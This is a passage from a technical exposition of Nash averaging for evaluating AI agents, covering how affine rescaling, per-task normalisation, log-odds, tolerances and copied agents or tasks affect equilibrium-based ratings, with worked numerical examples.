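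The order of steps also matters when an evaluator reports each agent's performance relative to a human baseline. Subtracting the human score on each task after computing the weights lowers all the ratings equally, but subtracting it before solving the table as a zero-sum game can change the weights.

Marris, Gemp and Piliouras call a game invariant-zero-sum if a positive affine change of each player's payoffs can make it zero-sum. This class includes constant-sum games, in which the payoffs always add up to the same number, and the game with 33 extra points. Such games have the same equilibria as their zero-sum counterparts, and players can still safely mix strategies from different equilibria. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is therefore still unique. But different equilibria may give a player different payoffs, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

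Agents D and E from the previous section are an example. D has all the weight in equilibrium, and task 1 can have any weight from one half to 1. D's rating is 5 whatever that weight is. If we add 4 points to the agents' payoffs on task 1, D's rating ranges from 7 to 9 depending on the weight, so the rule for choosing an equilibrium now affects even the top rating. Maximum entropy still gives the tasks equal weight, and D and E tie at 7.

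### What survives the change

The order and the ties survive, and so do the ratios between gaps. For any two strategies $x$ and $y$ of the same player,

$$\hat r_p(x) - \hat r_p(y) = s_p\,\big[r_p(x) - r_p(y)\big],$$

so when one gap is divided by another, $s_p$ cancels. Suppose a fourth agent, F, scores 80 on every task. B always does better, so F has no weight in the equilibrium. F's rating is 80, which is 5 points below B's, and B is 2/33 of a point below A. The larger gap is 82.5 times the smaller one. After the change to $2x - 50$, the gaps are 10 and 4/33, and the ratio is still 82.5.

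An affine change does not preserve ratios of the ratings themselves. A's rating is about 6% higher than F's in the original units and about 9% higher in the new ones. The sign of a rating isn't meaningful either, since a large enough offset can make every rating positive or negative. A claim that one agent is "twice as good" as another by Nash average depends on the choice of units.

Ratings can't be compared between different players' strategies, because each player's payoffs have a separate scale and offset. In the original table, agent A is rated 85.06 and task 1 is rated −85.06. Adding 33 points to the agents' payoffs on task 1 raises A's rating to 108.06 and leaves the task's rating unchanged. Likewise, in a game between attackers and defenders, an attacker with a higher rating than a defender isn't necessarily stronger. When both players choose from the same list of agents, rescaling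 only one player's payoffs gives each agent two different ratings, one for each role, but both sets of ratings still put the agents in the same order.

### Where the proof uses each condition

A negative scale would turn gains into losses. This can happen when an evaluator replaces accuracy, $x$, with an error rate, $100 - x$, and forgets to swap the players' goals. The player who picks agents then maximizes errors. In the three-task table, agent B makes 15 errors on every task, and no mix of agents guarantees more. B, which used to rank last, now gets all the weight in the equilibrium. A scale of zero would make all the ratings equal.

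All of a player's payoffs must also be multiplied by the same number. In matching pennies, each player picks one of two strategies. One player wins if the choices match, the other wins if they differ, and in equilibrium both players choose each strategy with probability one half. *Decomposition of games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2022) doubles all of the first player's payoffs, and the equilibrium does not change. Doubling them in just one column, however, lowers the second player's probability of choosing that column from one half to one third.

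The last step of the proof, where every strategy gets the same average offset, relies on the players choosing independently. If their choices were correlated, the opponents might play differently depending on the player's strategy, and the average offset could differ between strategies.

The theorem also assumes exact equilibria. Changing the units multiplies the tolerance $\epsilon$ of an approximate equilibrium by $s_p$, so a tolerance of 0.01 on win rates is the same as a tolerance of 1 on percentages. An evaluator who changes the units but not the tolerance may get a slightly different approximate equilibrium, and perhaps a different order among strategies that should tie.

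### Do any other changes preserve the equilibria?

Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, study the converse question of which payoff changes leave the equilibria unchanged in every game. They consider separable transformations, which replace each payoff with a function of that payoff alone. The function can differ for every player and every cell of the table. One of their examples replaces a player's four payoffs in a two-by-two game with, respectively, 10 minus twice the payoff, the payoff's fifth power, its exponential, and zero.

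Only positive affine transformations preserve the set of Nash equilibria in every game. They are also the only separable transformations that always preserve each player's best responses, the strategies that do best against a given choice by the others.

Tewolde (2021) gives a full proof, in a series of lemmas, in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*. With two players, a few small games are enough to show why the result holds. If the opponent is indifferent between all outcomes, every mix is a best response for the opponent, so a pair of mixes is an equilibrium exactly when the player's mix is a best response to the opponent's.

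Suppose the player receives the same payoff $z$ in every cell. All of the player's strategies are then equally good, and they must remain so after the transformation. The function can therefore depend only on the opponent's strategy $j$, so we can write it as $h_j$. It must be strictly increasing, because a strategy that does better against $j$ must still do better after the transformation.

Now let the opponent choose evenly between two strategies, and give the player these payoffs:

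| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy X | $z + \lambda$ | $w$ |
| Strategy Y | $z$ | $w + \lambda$ |

X and Y have the same expected payoff, so they must tie after the transformation too. This requires

$$h_1(z+\lambda) - h_1(z) = h_2(w+\lambda) - h_2(w).$$

Since $z$ and $w$ can be any numbers, raising a payoff by $\lambda$ always changes $h_j$ by the same amount, whatever the starting payoff and whichever strategy the opponent plays. If a rise of 1 adds $s$, then a rise of 2 adds $2s$, a rise of one half adds $s/2$, and so on for every fraction. Because $h_j$ is increasing, the same rule must hold for all other numbers. Hence $h_j(x) = sx + b_j$, the form in the rank-invariance theorem, where the scale $s$ is the same for every opponent strategy and the offset $b_j$ may vary.

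The result does not rule out other changes in particular games. Cubing the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors has no effect, because −1, 0 and 1 are their own cubes. If every payoff is either 0 or 1, any function that gives 1 a higher value than 0 acts on those two numbers like a positive affine change. Tewolde and Conitzer also note that the result might not apply to a transformation that is not separable, meaning that a new payoff depends on several old ones.

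However, preserving equilibria is not enough to preserve a ranking. Suppose we add agent H to the table, with a score of 75 on every task, and then swap its scores with F's. Neither agent is ever a best response, since B beats both on every task. The swap doesn't affect which tasks the other player should pick either, because each agent's own score is the same on every task. The equilibria are unchanged, but H now ranks above F.

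*Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2004) distinguishes three relations between games. Two games are best-response equivalent if each player's best responses are the same in both. They are better-response equivalent if, for every pair of a player's strategies, one is better than the other in the same situations in both games. They are von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalent if a positive affine change of each player's payoffs turns one game into the other. Each relation is stronger than the one before. Swapping F's and H's scores preserves only best-response equivalence. Better-response equivalence would be enough to preserve a Nash-average ranking, because it guarantees the same equilibria and the same order of strategies against the chosen mix.

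Game theorists had long used these relations to apply results from simple games to more complicated ones. In *Strategically Zero-Sum Games* (1978), Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial extended the theory of zero-sum games to a larger class that includes every invariant-zero-sum game. Later researchers used affine changes to apply fast equilibrium algorithms to games that were not originally zero-sum.

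### One representative for each class of games

Tewolde and Conitzer prove that deciding whether two games with three or more players have the same best responses is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Checking whether two games are affinely related is much easier, because an evaluator can convert both to a standard form and compare the results.

Marris, Gemp and Piliouras call their standard form the equilibrium-invariant embedding. For each combination of the others' strategies, it subtracts the average payoff over the player's own strategies:

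$$\bar G_p(a) = G_p(a) - \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{x} G_p(x, a_{-p}),$$

where $n_p$ is the number of strategies the player has. It then divides every entry by $\sqrt{\sum_a \bar G_p(a)^2}$, so that the squares of the player's payoffs add up to 1. The subtraction removes any offset and the division removes any scale.

In the three-agent table, the average scores on the tasks are 84.33, 84 and 86.67. After subtracting these, the evaluator divides by 22.39, which gives the agents' payoffs in standard form:

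| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.208 | 0.402 | −0.476 |
| Agent B | 0.030 | 0.045 | −0.074 |
| Agent C | −0.238 | −0.447 | 0.551 |

The table of $2x - 50$ and the table with 33 extra points on task 1 give the same numbers. The same procedure is applied separately to the payoffs of the player who picks tasks, with averages over the tasks for each agent. The standard form of a zero-sum game need not be zero-sum. For agent A on task 1, for example, the two standardised payoffs are 0.208 and −0.133.

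This conversion is not a separable transformation, because each new payoff depends on the other payoffs in the table. It still preserves the equilibria, because for any particular game it amounts to a positive affine change. The division fails only for a player whose own choice never affects their payoff, since subtracting the averages leaves only zeros and the divisor is then zero. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras divide by 1 in that case, and all of that player's strategies tie anyway.

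The standard form also shows how much of a payoff table is irrelevant to the ranking. The agents in the example have nine payoffs, but three offsets and one scale are arbitrary, which leaves five numbers. In a game with two players and two strategies each, the eight payoffs reduce to two numbers, one for each player, and each can be drawn as an angle on a circle. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras prove that no linear transformation can remove more than the offsets without changing the equilibria of some game. They also measure the distance between two games by the angles between their standardised payoffs, so games that differ only by a positive affine change are at distance zero.

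Converting payoffs to standard form discards some information that matters for other purposes. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −2 if both stay silent and −5 if both confess. If only one confesses, that player gets 0 and the other gets −9. In standard form, each gets −0.32 if both stay silent and 0.63 if both confess. Confessing is still the better choice whatever the other player does, and its Nash average is still higher than that of staying silent. But both players now do better if they both confess than if they both stay silent, so the dilemma has disappeared. The theorem guarantees that each player's ranking of their own strategies stays the same, but the outcome that is best for everyone can change.

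Marris, Gemp and Piliouras suggest that their standard form may be a more natural way to normalise payoffs than Balduzzi and colleagues' method. But the standard form does not make tasks comparable, because it divides all of a player's payoffs by the same number. If one Atari game awards hundreds of thousands of points and another awards dozens, agents' payoffs will still differ far more on the first after the conversion.

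## Which changes of scale can alter the ranking?

Rescaling one task but not the others can change a Nash-average ranking, and so can replacing win rates with log-odds. Even multiplying every payoff by the same number can change it if the software finds only an approximate equilibrium and its settings stay the same. The rank-invariance theorem covers only changes that multiply all of a player's payoffs by one factor and add an offset that doesn't depend on that player's own choice.

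### The units of a single task

Suppose agent J scores 3 on task 1 and 1 on task 2, while agent K scores 1 on task 1 and 2 on task 2. An evaluator then changes the units of task 2 but not of task 1.

| Change to task 2 | J's scores | K's scores | Weight on task 1 | J's Nash average | K's Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Multiply by 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
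| Divide by 4 | 3, 0.25 | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agents tie in the original units. Multiplying the task 2 scores by 4 puts J first, and dividing them by 4 puts K first. The agents' abilities are the same in all three rows.

The ranking changes because the task player's payoff is minus the score. When J is the agent, the task player originally gains 2 points by switching from task 1 to task 2, because J's score falls from 3 to 1. After the multiplication, the task player loses 1 point by making the same switch, because J's score rises from 3 to 4. Both agents now score higher on task 2 than on task 1, so the task player never picks task 2, and K's strength on that task no longer affects the ranking. For any multiplier from one half to 3, the task player still uses both tasks and the agents still tie, but outside that range the task player uses only one task.

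The plain average also depends on the units, but in the opposite direction. It ranks J first in the original units (2 to 1.5) and when task 2 is divided by 4, but K first when task 2 is multiplied by 4 (4.5 to 3.5). Scaling up a task's scores gives the task more influence on a plain average. In Nash averaging, it makes a task with positive scores look easy, and the task player avoids easy tasks. If the scores are negative, it makes the task look hard. Lanctot and colleagues report that on raw Atari scores the task player would put all its weight on Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000.

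Multiplying one task's scores breaks the theorem's conditions for both players, since the agents' payoffs no longer have a single scale either. But only the change to the task player's payoffs matters in this example. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras prove a second result, about scales that vary with the opponent's strategy. If the agents' payoffs on task $j$ are multiplied by $s_j$ and the task player's payoffs stay as they were, each equilibrium of the old game corresponds to one in the new game, with task weights

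$$\hat q_j = \frac{q_j/s_j}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{q_k}{s_k}.$$

Agent $i$'s new rating at that equilibrium is

$$\sum_j s_j S_{ij}\,\hat q_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j S_{ij}\,q_j,$$

which is the old rating divided by a number that is the same for every agent. If only the agents' payoffs on task 2 are multiplied by 4, the weight on task 1 rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and J and K tie at 10/3.

Even this weaker guarantee holds only if the game has a single equilibrium. The earlier agents D (5 on both tasks) and E (0 and 10) tie because maximum entropy gives the tasks equal weight. If the agents' payoffs on task 2 are halved, task 1 can have any weight from 1/3 to 1. Maximum entropy again selects 1/2, which now gives D a rating of 3.75 and E a rating of 2.5. They would still tie if task 1 had a weight of 1/3, but equal weights have higher entropy.

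Adding a constant to one task can change the ranking too. If J and K each get 3 extra points on task 2, their scores become (3, 4) and (1, 5). The task player then uses only task 1, and J wins 3 to 1. If they each lose 2 points on task 2, their scores become (3, −1) and (1, 0). The task player then uses only task 2, and K wins 0 to −1. For smaller changes, the task weights stay at 1/3 and 2/3 and the agents tie, but the agents' weights change. Adding 1 point to task 2 raises J's weight from 1/3 to 2/3, and adding 2 points raises it to 1. If more than 2 points are added, the task player uses only task 1.

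An evaluator might introduce such a constant by subtracting 25 percentage points from the scores on a four-option multiple-choice test, to correct for guessing, and leaving the other tests alone. This can't affect the order of plain averages, because every agent loses the same amount. For a plain average, the evaluator only has to decide how the tasks' units compare, but for Nash averaging they also have to decide how the zero points compare. Neither choice affects first place if one agent has the highest score on every task, since that agent has the highest rating under any task weights.

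### Win rates or log-odds?

When agents play one another, all the entries in the table are win rates, so they share a unit. The evaluator still has to choose between using the win rates directly and converting them to log-odds, as Balduzzi and colleagues do. Log-odds rise with the win rate, but not linearly. Raising the win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 1.21.

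Suppose program L beats M in 90% of games, M beats N in 60%, and N beats L in 60%. Two weaker programs, R and T, have these win rates against them:

| | Against L | Against M | Against N | Rating from win rates minus ½ | Rating from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 50% | 38% | −0.080 | −0.358 |
| T | 5% | 50% | 50% | −0.075 | −0.397 |
| Weight using win rates | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | | |
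| Weight using log-odds | 13.5% | 13.5% | 73.0% | | |

L, M and N tie at 0 on both scales. T ranks above R on win rates and below R on log-odds.

R's only weakness is a small one against N, the program with the most weight, while T has a severe weakness against L, which has much less weight. On win rates, T's shortfall against L (0.45) is 3.75 times R's against N (0.12), but N has 4 times L's weight, so R does worse overall. Log-odds enlarge differences near 0 and 1, so T's shortfall becomes 6.0 times R's. They also give more influence to L's lopsided record against M, which raises N's weight to 5.4 times L's. T now does worse overall because the ratio of shortfalls exceeds the ratio of weights.

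The choice between win rates and log-odds can also change which programs tie for first. Replace R and T with a single program, W, which wins 95% of its games against L, 45% against M and 38% against N. On win rates, W's rating is −0.013, so it ranks last, behind L, M and N, which tie for first. On log-odds, W has a positive expected payoff (0.012) against the mix of L, M and N, so that mix is no longer an equilibrium. The new equilibrium uses L, M and W, which tie at 0. N, which had about 73% of the weight before W entered, ranks last at −0.007.

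Researchers who train language models on human preferences face a similar choice. In Nash learning from human feedback, the strategies are possible responses to a prompt, and the payoff is the share of people who prefer one response to another. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study what happens when the payoff is instead a function $\Psi$ of that share. Setting $\Psi(t) = t$ gives the original method, and $\Psi(t) = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$ gives log-odds.

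Their first result concerns a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, known as a Condorcet winner. Assuming no exact ties, the equilibrium strategy is always this response alone if and only if

$$\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t \ge \tfrac12 \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t < \tfrac12.$$

Win rates and log-odds both satisfy this condition, so choosing between them can't change a Nash-average ranking when one agent beats all the others. Each agent's rating then depends only on its win rate against that champion, and any increasing function keeps those win rates in the same order.

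Without a champion, the result is weaker. Shi and colleagues show that if $\Psi$ is continuous and treats wins and losses symmetrically, so that $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$, the equilibrium uses only members of the Smith set, the smallest set of agents who each beat everyone outside it. Such a change of scale therefore cannot bring an agent from outside the Smith set into the support. But L, M, N and W are all in the Smith set of their group, so the result does not restrict which of them tie for first.

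Another scale ignores the size of a majority, so that 51% counts the same as 99%. It scores a win as 1, a loss as −1 and an even record as 0. L, M and N then have equal weights and R and T are both rated −1/3, so three reasonable scales produce three different results for R and T.

Win rates have a more direct interpretation than log-odds. If two people each draw a program at random from their chosen mixes and play one game, the expected win rate is the probability that the first person wins. Average log-odds have no such meaning and can be misleading. A program that wins 99% of its games against one opponent and 25% against each of two others wins slightly less than half its games if the three are equally likely, yet its average log-odds are 0.80, which would suggest a clear favourite. Using win rates also connects the method to voting theory. According to *Deviation Ratings*, Nash averaging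 is a rediscovery of an existing voting rule, maximal lotteries, extended to other zero-sum payoffs.

Log-odds instead make it easy to separate skill from rock-paper-scissors effects, because they equal differences in skill when each agent has a single skill number, as in the Elo ratings used for chess. This is a reason to analyse the table in log-odds, but a much weaker reason to have the imaginary players maximise them.

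Log-odds also require a choice about how to count perfect records, because a 100% win rate has infinite log-odds. Among the three Go programs, counting the policy version's perfect record against Zen as 99.9% instead of 99% raises the value version's weight from 79% to 85%. Win rates need no such adjustment and give it a weight of 62.5%. The three programs tie in every case, but a fourth program outside the support would be rated against a different mix each time.

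### Tolerances and temperatures

When payoffs are rescaled, the tolerance of an approximate equilibrium has to be rescaled with them, or the ranking can change. Suppose a program analyzes the earlier table of three agents and three tasks. It starts with equal weights on all the agents and all the tasks, and stops once neither player can gain more than 0.02 by switching. With scores out of 100, each player can initially gain 1 point (the agents' player by switching to A and the task player by switching to task 2), so the program continues. If the evaluator writes the scores as fractions, the same gain is 0.01, and the program stops immediately. Its ratings are then the plain averages, which rank the agents in the order A, B, C, instead of the Nash averages, which put A and C in a tie ahead of B.

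Marris, Gemp and Piliouras include this adjustment in their standard form, which divides the tolerance by the same number as the payoffs. In that table, the agents' payoffs are divided by 22.39, so a tolerance of 0.02 points becomes about 0.0009.

Some methods make the players imprecise on purpose. Exact equilibria can jump when a payoff changes slightly, and Balduzzi and colleagues mention perturbed best responses as a more stable approximation. A common version is the logit equilibrium, also called a quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses strategy $i$ with a probability proportional to

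$$e^{u_i/\tau},$$

where $u_i$ is the strategy's expected payoff against the other player's mix, and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. At a high temperature the players choose almost evenly. At a low temperature they nearly always choose a best response.

Doubling the payoffs has the same effect on the mix as halving the temperature, so the mix changes unless the evaluator also doubles the temperature. Rescaling can reverse the ranking of J and K. At a temperature of 1, the task player puts 36% of the weight on task 1, and the ratings are 1.72 for J and 1.64 for K. If every score is multiplied by 10 and the temperature stays at 1, the weight on task 1 falls to 31%, and the ratings become 16.3 for J and 16.9 for K.

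When payoffs are small relative to the temperature, both players choose almost evenly among their options, so the ratings are close to the plain averages, which favour J. When payoffs are large, the mixes approach the exact equilibrium, in which K has two thirds of the agents' weight. In a logit equilibrium, an agent can have more weight than another only if its rating is higher, so K is rated slightly above J. This lead, as a fraction of the ratings, disappears only in the limit. α-Rank, a rating method based on a model of evolution, has the same problem with its intensity parameter.

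Marris, Gemp and Piliouras suggest that their standard form may also preserve quantal response equilibria, but leave this for later work. The logit case can be worked out from the formula above. Adding an offset that doesn't depend on the player's own strategy multiplies all of that player's exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Dividing the payoffs changes the probabilities, so the standard form preserves a logit equilibrium only if each player's temperature is divided by the same number as that player's payoffs.

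### Putting benchmark scores on a common scale

Most benchmark suites mix tasks with unrelated units. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a widely used collection of Atari 2600 games for testing AI agents, warned that each game has its own scale and that scores on two games are hard to compare. It proposed normalising each score with a range chosen for that game:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}.$$

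The range used to rescale each game's scores can come from random play, a set of baseline agents or the agents under comparison. Each choice is a positive affine change within a game, but the scale and offset differ between games, so the rank-invariance theorem doesn't cover switching between these choices.

Researchers often use the human-normalised score, which sets random play to 0 and a professional human tester to 1. *ANO* (2026) uses this formula for Atari, and for robot-control tasks it replaces the human's score with that of TD3, a trained learning program. The size of one unit varies greatly between games. In the reference scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), random play gets 0.1 in Boxing and the human gets 12.1, so one unit is 12 points. In Private Eye, random play gets 24.9 and the human gets 69,571.3, so one unit is about 69,500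 points.

Suppose agent V scores 400 in Breakout and 100 in Private Eye, and agent X scores 300 and 200. The reference scores for Breakout are 1.7 and 30.5.

| | Breakout, human-normalised | Private Eye, human-normalised | Mean | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 13.8 | 0.0011 | 6.9 | 0.0011 |
| X | 10.4 | 0.0025 | 5.2 | 0.0025 |

The mean puts V first because of Breakout. *The Reactor* (2017) criticised mean human-normalised scores for this bias, which implicitly gives more weight to games that computers are good at and humans are bad at. Nash averaging has the opposite bias. It gives all the weight to Private Eye, where both agents do very badly by human standards, and puts X first because of 100 points in a game where a human can score nearly 70,000.

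Some researchers cap the human-normalised score at 1 and raise negative values to 0. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes the capped score as widely used, partly because it emphasises games in which agents are still below human level. Capping isn't an affine change, even within one game. It makes an agent that plays every game at twice the human level tie with one that plays at five times that level, whatever the task weights.

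When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to Atari, they set each game's range from the agents' scores. For each game they subtracted the lowest score in the table and then divided by the highest remaining value, so the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. This min-max scaling removes the arbitrary units. All three versions of the table for J and K become (1, 0) and (0, 1), so J and K tie at one half, and V and X also tie.

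However, the units now depend on which agents are in the table. Suppose P, Q and U attempt two tasks, and then the evaluator adds agent Z, which fails both:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Nash average without Z | Nash average with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 50 | 0.417 | 0.727 |
| Q | 7 | 75 | 0.583 | 0.727 |
| U | 0 | 100 | 0.583 | 0.545 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | | 0 |

Without Z, the range on task 2 is 50 to 100, so P's score there is 0. With Z, the range is 0 to 100, and P's score is 0.5. Adding Z moves P from last place to a tie for first, and U falls behind P. Z has no weight in the equilibrium and affects the ranking only by changing the normalisation.

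Fixed reference points avoid this problem. They can be human scores or, as *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) describes, the lowest and highest possible scores in each game. That paper favors human scores because min-max scores don't show how far an agent is from human level. With fixed limits, though, a game whose maximum is far above any agent's score will look hard, and Nash averaging may give it all the weight.

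*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) divides the score on each task by that of the best mix of agents trained so far, which is a Nash equilibrium, and updates this reference as better agents appear. This helps when nobody knows the best possible score on a task. However, an old agent's normalised scores can change without any new test of that agent, so a fair comparison has to use the same version of the references throughout.

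### Does the standard form settle the units?

J and K can test the suggestion by Marris, Gemp and Piliouras that their standard form may be a more natural normalisation than min-max scaling. If the standard form settled the relative units of tasks, it would turn the original table and the table with task 2 multiplied by 4 into the same game. It doesn't:

| | Agents' player: task 1, task 2 | Task player: task 1, task 2 |
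|---|---|---|
| J, original | 0.63, −0.32 | −0.63, 0.63 |
| K, original | −0.63, 0.32 | 0.32, −0.32 |
| J, task 2 multiplied by 4 | 0.32, −0.63 | 0.10, −0.10 |
| K, task 2 multiplied by 4 | −0.32, 0.63 | 0.70, −0.70 |

In the original game, the task player prefers task 2 against J and task 1 against K, while in the other game it prefers task 1 against both. J and K therefore tie in the first standard form, and J wins in the second. These results must match those from before the conversion, because the standard form preserves the ranking of whatever table the evaluator supplies, including any effect of arbitrary units.

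The same paper has a second standard form that normalises more strongly. For each opponent strategy, it subtracts the player's average payoff and divides by the size of what remains, so the agents' payoffs have a separate scale for every task. This makes the agents' payoffs identical in the two versions of the table: 0.71 and −0.71 for J, −0.71 and 0.71 for K. But the task player's payoffs have a separate scale for every agent, so normalising them doesn't change which task the player prefers against a given agent. Against J, the task player still prefers task 2 in one version and task 1 in the other, so the second standard form fails the test too.

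An evaluator could apply its first step to the scores themselves, subtracting each task's mean, dividing by the square root of the sum of squared deviations and solving the result as a zero-sum game. Like min-max scaling, this would remove the units of every task, but the two methods can produce different rankings. For P, Q, U and Z, min-max scaling ties P and Q for first, while the alternative ties Q and U for first with ratings of 0.27 and puts P third with 0.14.

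The table of scores doesn't show which method is right, because the methods differ in how much they count a point on one task relative to a point on another. Using human reference scores sets these relative values by convention, and the choice of reference can still be partly arbitrary. For three Atari games, *ANO* takes human scores of 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000 from a different source than for the rest. Lanctot and colleagues avoid comparing points across tasks by treating each task as a voter that only ranks the agents, but their approach counts a win by one point the same as a win by a thousand.

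## Do copies of an agent or a task change the ratings?

Adding an exact copy of an agent or task leaves every Nash average unchanged if the original game has only one equilibrium. If it has several, a copy can change the ratings and even reverse the order of two agents.

A rating method is clone-invariant if adding an exact copy of a strategy leaves all existing ratings unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. A copy is exact if replacing the original with it never changes any player's payoff. Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to be clone-invariant.

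A positive affine transformation changes a game's payoffs but not its list of strategies, while copying lengthens the list and keeps the payoffs. A rating method can be affine invariant without being clone invariant, or the reverse. The plain average keeps its ranking under every positive affine change, but adding a near-copy of one task reversed it. If agents are rated by their lowest score, copying a task can't change the ratings, but adding the same number of points to every agent's score on one task can change the ranking. For example, agents J (3 and 1 on the two tasks) and K (1 and 2) both have a lowest score of 1, but if both get 2 extra points on task 2, J's lowest score rises to 3 while K's stays at 1.

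Copies are a practical problem for public leaderboards. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that a developer can easily crowd a leaderboard by releasing several closely related versions of a language model. Users can also duplicate prompts on Chatbot Arena, where anyone can submit any prompt any number of times and compare two models' answers. *Deviation Ratings* warns that someone could inflate a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that the model handles well.

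Some people would want repeated prompts to count, because if each prompt is a voter and the models are candidates, a thousand people with the same request should count for more than one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but argue that an open system needs protection against repeated prompts as well as repeated models.

### A copy in a cycle

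Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agents in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6 (a 99% win rate). They then add a copy of C.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Average before | Average after | Nash average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
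| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now ranks first by plain average only because the agent it beats appears twice. With ten versions of C in the table, B's average would be 3.45.

Before C is copied, Nash averaging gives each agent a weight of one third. Afterwards, A and B keep their thirds, and the two versions of C can share the remaining third in any way. Nash averaging chooses the maximum-entropy split, which gives them a sixth each. A's expected payoff is still 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, and the other agents are still rated 0 too.

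### A near-copy of a task

In the table of three agents and three tasks, a variant of task 3 moved agent C from last place to first on the plain average, but it doesn't change the Nash averages. The equilibrium mix of agents (20/33 on A and 13/33 on C) scores 85.27 on the variant and 85.06 on tasks 1 and 3, so the task player never picks the variant. A and C still tie at 85.06, and B stays at 85.

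This result depends on the direction of the small differences. The variant gives A one point more than task 3 does, and B and C one point less. Reversing those differences produces another near-copy with a different outcome:

| | Variant used above | Nash average with it | Reversed variant | Nash average with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 77 | 85.06 | 75 | 85.05 |
| Agent B | 84 | 85 | 86 | 85.05 |
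| Agent C | 98 | 85.06 | 100 | 85.05 |

The equilibrium mix of agents scores only 84.85 on the reversed variant, so the task player starts to use it. The new task weights are 70% on task 1, 25% on task 3 and 5% on the variant. B rises from last place to a three-way tie for first, even though no rating has moved by more than 0.05 of a point.

Balduzzi and colleagues recommend "maximally inclusive" evaluation, arguing that extra tasks and agents do no harm beyond requiring more computation. Clone invariance supports this only for exact copies. Khalaf and colleagues extend the idea to weaker clones, which do no better than the original against any opponent, as an outdated version of a model might. If an equilibrium mix includes a weaker clone, moving the clone's weight to the original still gives an equilibrium mix, because the move never lowers the payoff. Neither variant of task 3 is a weaker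 clone, since each is harder than task 3 for some agents and easier for others.

### Why the equilibria correspond

When agents play one another, a mix $p$ is an equilibrium mix exactly when no agent $i$ has a positive expected payoff, $\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j$, against it. Now copy agent $n$ and call the copy $n+1$. If $p'$ is a mix in the enlarged game, agent $i$'s expected payoff against it is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} A_{ij}\,p'_j \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} A_{ij}\,p'_j \;+\; A_{in}\,(p'_n + p'_{n+1}),$$

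because $A_{i,n+1} = A_{in}$. Only the total weight on the two versions matters. Each agent therefore has the same expected payoff against $p'$ as against the merged mix, in which agent $n$ has all of that weight. The copy has the same payoffs as agent $n$, so it adds no new condition. Hence $p'$ is an equilibrium mix in the enlarged game exactly when the merged mix is one in the original game.

The equation also shows that the two mixes produce the same ratings. If the original game has only one equilibrium, merging the copies turns every equilibrium of the enlarged game into that one, so adding copies can't change the ratings. This holds for any number of copies, however the evaluator chooses among the new equilibria.

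When agents are rated on tasks, copying an agent leaves the agents' ratings unchanged, even if there are several equilibria. The copy only repeats a constraint in the task player's linear program, so the task player has the same equilibrium mixes as before and maximum entropy selects the same one. Copying a task may change the agents' ratings, because it gives the task player a new strategy.

### Where maximum entropy breaks the correspondence

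Balduzzi and colleagues state clone invariance as a theorem, with no condition on the number of equilibria. Their formal definition requires the agent and its copy to split the agent's old weight equally, and every other weight to stay the same. They prove that the resulting mix is an equilibrium, but not that it has the highest entropy among all equilibria.

It may not. Splitting agent $n$'s weight equally between two versions raises the entropy of a mix from $H(p)$ to

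$$H(p) + p_n \log 2.$$

The extra term grows with agent $n$'s weight, so if the original game has several equilibria, maximum entropy may select one that gives the copied agent more weight than before.

Agents D (5 on both tasks) and E (0 and 10), for example, tied at 5 because maximum entropy gave task 1 a weight of one half, the lowest that any equilibrium allows. If an evaluator copies task 1, maximum entropy gives one third of the weight to each of its two versions and one third to task 2. Task 1 now has two thirds of the weight, so E's rating falls to 3.33 while D's stays at 5. With nine versions of task 1, E's rating would be 1.

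In games between agents, adding a copy of an agent can reverse the order of two agents in the ranking. Suppose A1 and A2 draw with each other, and so do B and C. A1 beats B by 1 and C by 2.2, while A2 beats B by 2 and C by 0.9. If these margins are log-odds, A1 and A2 win between 71% and 90% of their games against B and C.

| | Payoff against A1 | Payoff against A2 | Nash average | Nash average after copying A2 |
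|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
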